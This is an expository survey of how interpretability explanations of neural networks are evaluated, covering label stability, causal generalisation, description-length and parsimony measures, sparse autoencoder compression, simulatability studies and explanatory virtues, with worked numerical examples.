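Yan and colleagues also test whether a label depends on the particular images in the sample. They resample the images 100 times, choose a label each time, and report the most frequent labels that together account for at least 95 of the runs. On an image classifier, one labelling method gave fairly stable and concrete labels, while another gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering".

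The paper claims a minimum probability that the reported set contains the right label, provided that this label is among the candidates and beats the others by a clear margin. This claim needs caution because the calculation treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images. An unrepresentative sample could skew the results of every run in the same way. The formula at the end of the proof also differs from the one in the theorem.

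Neither guarantee covers distribution shift, because both assume that the sample comes from the distribution of interest. Yan and colleagues imagine a neuron in an X-ray model that seems to detect cloudy areas in the lungs but responds to a hospital's markings. If the two always occur together in the sample, more images from the same hospital won't expose the mistake.

### Which evidence supports a general claim?

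*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* uses a model's refusal of harmful requests to separate three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Some activations predict refusal | We can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | It will work on new attempts to evade the model's safeguards |
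| On one harmful prompt that the model answered, a specific change would have made it refuse | The claim about this run | The same claim about other prompts |

Researchers can run a neural network again on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas doctors can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. For neural networks, the paper therefore seems to overstate the difficulty when it describes claims about a single run as especially hard to establish. The hard part is extending the result to other prompts.

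The researchers checked 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. Some papers, for example, tested a single distribution but drew conclusions beyond it. The researchers call these only potential gaps, because they judged the strength of a claim partly by verbs such as "encodes", which authors use in different ways.

They recommend stating which variation in the data a claim depends on. If positive reviews in a dataset are always about films and negative ones always about restaurants, a method can't separate sentiment from topic. A direction labeled "sentiment" may then fail on a negative film review. Researchers who know this can look for such reviews before they rely on the label.

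This argument also applies to people who care only whether a method works in practice. Success on a test task is evidence about a new task only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the test task but fail on the new one. But Li and colleagues' results suggest that not every general claim needs a causal explanation. If the claim is only that a pattern predicts behaviour on new inputs, researchers can test that prediction directly.

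For causal claims, the paper points to the theory of *transportability*, which gives conditions under which an effect measured in one population also holds in another. To apply it, researchers need to know how the new inputs differ from the old ones. It is still an open question whether these conditions can predict, before a language model is edited, which prompts the edit will work on.

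## What makes a proxy more understandable, and what does that cost in accuracy?

The most faithful proxy for a network is the network itself, because it agrees with the target at every step on every input, but it is no easier to follow. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the full record of a network's calculations on an input the *straightforward explanation*. This record meets all their conditions for a mechanistic explanation and is as accurate as possible, but it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and yields no new predictions.

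At the other extreme, the interpretation "it computes a function" is easy to grasp and true of every network. Sun and Toneva express it as a causal model with a single variable, which holds the network's output. They define an interpretation's *interpretive compression* as the largest distance between any two networks that implement it. A circuit used as its own interpretation has one implementation, and therefore no compression, if we allow only one way of matching the two. The one-variable model fits every circuit with the right outputs, so its compression is as high as possible if we allow every alignment map. A useful proxy falls between these two extremes.

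### Counting the bits

One way to compare such proxies is to imagine describing the network's behaviour to someone in as few bits as possible. We send an explanation, followed by corrections for whatever it gets wrong. The *description length* is the sum of the two:

$$L(\text{behaviour}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{explanation})$$

The invented network adds three digits but gives an answer 2 too low whenever the total is above 20, which happens on 84 of the 1,000 inputs. Sending each correction takes 15 bits, 10 for the position of the input and 5 for the output. The lengths of the sentences below are also invented.

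| Explanation | Its length | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It computes a function" | 5 | 5,000 | 5,005 |
| "It adds the digits" | 30 | 1,260 | 1,290 |
| "It adds the digits, then subtracts 2 if the total is above 20" | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| A list of all 1,000 outputs | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |

The two useless explanations cost almost the same, because either way we end up sending every output.

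Statisticians often choose the lowest total because their data contain noise, and adding the two lengths helps them avoid models that describe the noise. Gauderis and colleagues point out that we can calculate exactly what a trained network does, so they instead set a limit on the error and look for the shortest explanation within it. If we accept errors on 10% of inputs, "it adds the digits" is good enough, since it is wrong on 8.4%, but at a limit of 5% we need the 60-bit version.

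The explanation with the lowest total can also leave out something important. Suppose the flaw affected only two inputs. Correcting them would take 30 bits, the same as adding the flaw to the explanation. If the flaw took slightly more bits to describe, the explanation with the lowest total would omit it, which would be a bad choice if we cared about those two inputs.

The example compares only outputs, so an explanation that adds $b + c$ first would fit as well as one that adds $a + b$ first. To account for the mechanism too, Gauderis and colleagues apply the limit to every part that the explanation covers. They also measure the error as a distance, which is easier to calculate than the length of the corrections.

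### When a simpler structure gives a simpler explanation

The length of an explanation depends on what the listener already knows, so a computer can't easily minimise it. Gauderis and colleagues replace this length with the sum of two terms. The *representation complexity* $L^{\text{rep}}$ measures how much it takes to write down the network's parts and their wiring. The *interpretation complexity* $L^{\text{int}}$ measures how much it takes to relate those parts to human concepts.

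They calculate the representation complexity for their classifier of animals and colours, which takes 64 numbers as input. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each part or connection counts as 16.

| Structure | Wiring | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large matrix | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
| Animal and colour parts that share a step | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| Colour part reads only its own input | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

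Splitting the matrix into parts more than triples the wiring's contribution to the total, but reduces the weights' contribution by a larger amount. If we kept splitting, the increase from the wiring would eventually exceed the reduction from the weights.

A new structure $M'$ makes the whole description no longer than the old structure $M$ did if

$$L^{\text{rep}}(M) - L^{\text{rep}}(M') \;\ge\; L^{\text{int}}(M') - L^{\text{int}}(M)$$

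Gauderis and colleagues call this the *parsimony criterion*. The last step in the table saves 80 bits, and separating the colour part doesn't make it harder to interpret, so the step meets the criterion. If the new parts had needed 100 more bits to explain, the whole description would have grown by 20 bits.

Nobody can measure the right-hand side directly. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people find easier to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If the code ranks structures correctly, one with a shorter description is never harder to interpret, and the criterion always holds. But checking the ranking requires knowing what people find easy, which is what we wanted to measure. The sum is also only an upper limit on the length of the explanation, so reducing it doesn't necessarily make the explanation shorter.

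### Sparse autoencoders as messages

An earlier proposal applied description length to sparse autoencoders, which researchers usually train to keep the number of active features low. Taken to the extreme, this goal would produce an autoencoder with one feature for every possible text and exactly one active at a time. It would be perfectly sparse, but it would only be a list of memorised texts.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, therefore also count the bits needed to say which features are active. If $k$ of $D$ features are active and each activation takes $B$ bits, the message for one token takes at most about

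$$k\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

The recipient also needs the decoder directions, but one copy serves for every token, so we can ignore that cost if there is enough text. For GPT-2 small, with $B = 7$, the formula gives:

| Message | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| The raw activations | $768 \times 7$ | 5,376 |
| A published autoencoder | $65 \times (7 + \log_2 25{,}000)$ | 1,405 |
| One feature for every possible 128-token text | $7 + 128 \log_2 50{,}257$ | about 2,006 |

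The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last message, apparently because it multiplies by 7 where the formula adds 7. The autoencoder has the shortest message either way.

Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder loses 7% of the variance while the other two messages lose nothing. It may be more unfair than they suggest. If the 768 activations were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, we could in theory send them in about 1,470 bits with the same 7% loss. Much of the apparent saving over the raw activations could therefore come from allowing that loss.

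The method is more convincing as a way to choose between autoencoders with the same error. Suppose two properties, A and B, each occur on 10% of tokens. An autoencoder can have one feature for each, or it can split them into three features: "A only", "B only" and "both". Here is what this costs if we encode each feature separately and as efficiently as possible:

| | Active features per token | Bits per token |
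|---|---|---|
| Two features | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Three features, A and B independent | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Three features, A and B together on 9% of tokens | 0.11 | 0.60 |

Splitting always scores better when we count active features, but when we count bits it scores better only if A and B occur together often enough to make "both" a useful category.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders of different widths on handwritten digits and compared the ones that had the same reconstruction error. The widest had features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, and the narrowest had features that looked like small fragments. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features that looked like longer strokes, which could appear in several digits. These strokes look like the most natural parts of a digit, but the researchers judged that by eye.

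### Is a short explanation an understandable one?

A description can be short but unreadable, like a compressed computer file, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require *independent additivity*. This means that we must be able to understand each feature separately, and that combining the features' separate explanations must roughly explain what they mean when active together. Otherwise, we would have to learn what every combination means, and even 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs.

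A short explanation can also be too much work to use. A few lines of code can define the digits of pi, but a person who reads them still won't know the thousandth digit. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so are poor models of people.

A more direct test is whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do, which researchers call *simulatability*. Hong and Roth (2026) tested this in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, using 50 yes-or-no questions and seven changed versions of each. Participants saw a question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version. They did this with and without an explanation GPT-4 had written. The explanations made their predictions more accurate, and the reasons participants gave for their guesses also suggested that the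 explanations helped. How much they helped depended strongly on how the question had changed.

Explanations also helped language models that took the same test, raising accuracy by an average of about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one. Some of this gain may come from the models answering more often. On one type of question, the weaker model was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations, which is worse than guessing and suggests that it often declined to answer. The people had to guess every time, so answering more often can't explain their improvement.

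Hong and Roth tested explanations that a model wrote about itself, so their results may not apply to circuits or attribution graphs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) included features from sparse autoencoders, but had language models, rather than people, predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's occupation from a biography. Half of the test examples were ones the classifier got wrong, so always giving the correct label would score 50%.

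On several datasets, the language model scored above 70% with only a description of the task and the names of the classes. That score required it to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, which it could probably do because the same examples were hard for both. Adding explanations usually raised the score only a little. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", while another used "Professor" and "Faculty". Both sets of explanations led to the same average score of 71.2%.

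Researchers can try to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues then tried an "explanation" that only stated which class each label stood for. It beat every real method they tested, although it contained no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including this baseline, using several language models, and testing on more of the classifier's mistakes. The last seems especially useful, because someone who knows the task can predict a classifier's correct answers without understanding the classifier.

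*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also uses a model in place of people, and justifies this with earlier evidence that simulatability scores correlate with people's ratings of explanations. Because of this correlation, the scores could help us rank explanations even if they exaggerate how much the explanations help. But people may rate an explanation highly because it sounds convincing, so their ratings may not be a good standard either.

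### Accurate labels for uninteresting features

Researchers test feature labels in a similar way, using language models because a sparse autoencoder can have far too many features for people to check. One model writes a label from texts that activate a feature, and another uses the label to predict where the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights.

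The scores were often similar for the trained and random versions, especially in the larger models. They fell to about chance only when each occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so that the network couldn't recognise repeated words.

The labels for the random networks may have been correct. Features in those networks tended to respond to one or a few words, and a label such as "the word 'table'" is easy to write and use. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. The score measures how well a label predicts a feature's activity, so a simple feature can score as well as an important one. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how abstract the features are.

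Some scores also fail to detect bad labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) puts 19 evaluation methods into one framework and checks how their scores change when labels are missing or extra. Most of the common scores failed at least one of these checks. For instance, if we look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most, the label "animal" will seem perfect for a neuron that detects dogs, because all of those inputs show animals. AUROC, one of the scores for which Yan and colleagues calculated margins of error, is among those the paper says researchers shouldn't rely on alone, so a label with a high AUROC and a narrow margin of error can still be a bad one.

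### Explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that simplicity is only one of several qualities to look for. They begin *Evaluating Explanations* with a case in which two teams gave apparently valid explanations of the same model, but the mechanisms contradicted each other. To choose between such explanations, they collect *explanatory virtues* from the philosophy of science. These are properties that, in their view, make an explanation more likely to be true. They consider three especially important:

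- *Simplicity*: we can count the things an explanation mentions, the bits needed to state it, or the length of the shortest program that produces it. These measures can disagree, as they did for sparse autoencoders.
- *Fruitfulness*: the explanation predicts data that researchers didn't use to find it.
- *Being hard to vary*: no small change to the explanation $E$ improves its balance of accuracy and complexity. Formally, $E$ is at a local maximum of

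$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is the complexity of $E$.

If we measure complexity in bits and use base-2 logarithms, this is the negative of the total description length, because the corrections take $-\log_2 P(\text{data} \mid E)$ bits. In the three-digit example, "it adds the digits" is easy to vary because adding the rule about totals above 20 takes 30 bits and shortens the corrections by 1,260 bits.

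Other virtues concern how explanations fit together. An explanation has more *unification* if it connects observations that would otherwise seem unrelated, and it is *nomological* if it appeals to general laws about neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge four methods by how far each encourages these virtues:

| Method | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar inputs or activations | Simple and falsifiable | Gives no causal steps and is usually not very accurate |
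| Sparse autoencoders | Accurate, falsifiable and tested on new data | Can be easy to vary, because some features barely affect the output |
| Circuits | Falsifiable and tested with interventions | Studied one at a time, with few general laws to connect them |
| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity together | Nobody knows how to apply them to much larger models |

They compare listing a model's features to naming every species of beetle without learning how the species evolved or interact. They want interpretability researchers to look for general principles and for components that explain many behaviours. The two-head circuit that continues repeated text is one such component, because models seem to reuse it for many tasks.

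The ratings are the researchers' own judgements of what a method rewards, so a high rating doesn't mean that a particular explanation is true. The claim that the virtues indicate truth comes from philosophy and has had little testing on networks with known mechanisms. It can fail in simple cases like the network with two pathways, where choosing the smallest circuit led us to leave out a real pathway.

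### Can an inaccurate proxy give understanding?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi value simplicity because they think it points to the truth. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends simple proxies even when they are false. He compares them to *idealised* models in science, which misrepresent their targets but still help us understand them. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, but it still helps explain why the pressure rises when we squeeze a gas into a smaller space.

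We can rely on a proxy that is sometimes wrong if we know roughly when it fails. Physicists rely on the ideal gas law in this way, because they know it fails in conditions such as very high pressures. Suppose the proxy "it adds the digits" is wrong on 8.4% of inputs. If we know that it fails only for totals above 20, we can rely on it for the other inputs. If we know only the error rate, we can't tell whether to trust it on the next input, and Rudin's objection holds that we can't rely on an explanation that is sometimes wrong.

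A proxy can mislead us even when we know where it fails, if the part it gets wrong is what we are asking about. For example, a proxy for a risk score might use race when the score itself does not. Even if the proxy predicted the scores well for a known group of people, it would mislead us about whether the score depends on race.

Whether a simplification is acceptable depends on the question we want to answer. An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed. This matters little if we want to know which information reached the output through those patterns, but the graph doesn't explain why the model attended where it did.
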